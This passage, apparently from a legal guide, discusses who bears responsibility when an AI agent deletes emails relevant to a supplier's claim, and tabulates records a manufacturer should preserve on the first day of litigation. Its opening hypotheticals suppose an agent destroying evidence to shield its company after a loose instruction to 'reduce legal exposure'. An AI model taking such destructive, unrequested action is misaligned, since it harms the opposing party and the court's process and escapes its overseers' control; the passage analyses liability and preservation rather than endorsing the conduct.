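A court could compare the agent to an employee. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees do as part of their jobs. If a buyer destroyed emails to protect the manufacturer from Supplier C's claim, the manufacturer might face severe measures even if no director knew. If an agent destroyed them, Supplier C might cite a line in the agent's saved reasoning, such as "These emails could be used against us." But written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why a model acted, and it is doubtful whether a model can have intent in the legal sense.

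Treating the agent as software fits the rule better. A court would then ask what the people in charge of the agent knew and did, as it would with an automatic deletion schedule. Under the 2006 notes, a party may not let a routine operation continue in order to destroy information it must keep. If a manager knew that the agent was deleting Supplier C's emails and left it running so that they would be deleted, the manager's intent could count as the manufacturer's. If an administrator merely forgot to change a permission, the court could only repair the harm to Supplier C's case.

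This approach could let a firm benefit from deletions that nobody ordered. A manager might tell the agent to "reduce our legal exposure" and never ask how it did so. But courts can infer intent from circumstances, and a manager who ignored three alerts about missing files would have trouble claiming ignorance. If the evidence shows only carelessness, the court could still let the jury hear about the deletion. The gateway's log would matter either way, because it records the agent's deletion calls and the name of anyone who changed its permissions.

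### Day one of Supplier C's claim

The table lists what the manufacturer should freeze on 2 December, the day of the phone call.

| Material | Where it is | Action on day one | What may be lost already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and tool results from the June task | Manufacturer's log store | Cancel the deletion due on 9 December and make a copy | Nothing, if the log was complete |
| The agent's notes | Memory store and its backups | Copy both and save all later versions | Notes overwritten since June that are in no backup or saved context |
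| June instructions, tool list and permissions | Quality and access systems | Keep the old versions | Nothing, if the systems keep past versions |
| Emails with Supplier C | Mail server | Suspend deletion in the agent's and buyers' mailboxes | Drafts that the agent rewrote without saving |
| Spending mandate, stock plan and approvals | Purchasing and quality systems | Lock the records | Nothing |
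| Messages between sub-agents | Temporary storage | Stop the automatic clean-up | June messages that the gateway did not log |
| Provider's copy of the exchange | Provider's servers | Ask in writing for anything that remains | Everything more than 30 days old |
| The model version used in June | Provider's servers | Ask how long it will stay available | The chance to rerun the task, if the provider has withdrawn it |
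| Staff messages and AI chats about Supplier C | Phones, office software and personal accounts | Send the hold notice and copy relevant messages | Temporary chats |

Other records can fill some of the gaps. If the agent overwrote a note in August, a July backup or the context of a later task may still contain the original text. But the activity inside the model during the June task is almost certainly gone, because providers do not normally save it.

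The manufacturer should also stop the agent from emailing Supplier C, which could use an apology or another promise as evidence.

Because the log has a separate field for the supplier, a search might return 60 tasks involving Supplier C. At ten minutes each, the lawyers could review them in ten hours. They would remove privileged material, give the other side a list of what they had withheld, and ask the court to restrict the use of other suppliers' prices. They should hand over the June context in its original format with a readable copy. The hold lasts until the case and any appeal are over.
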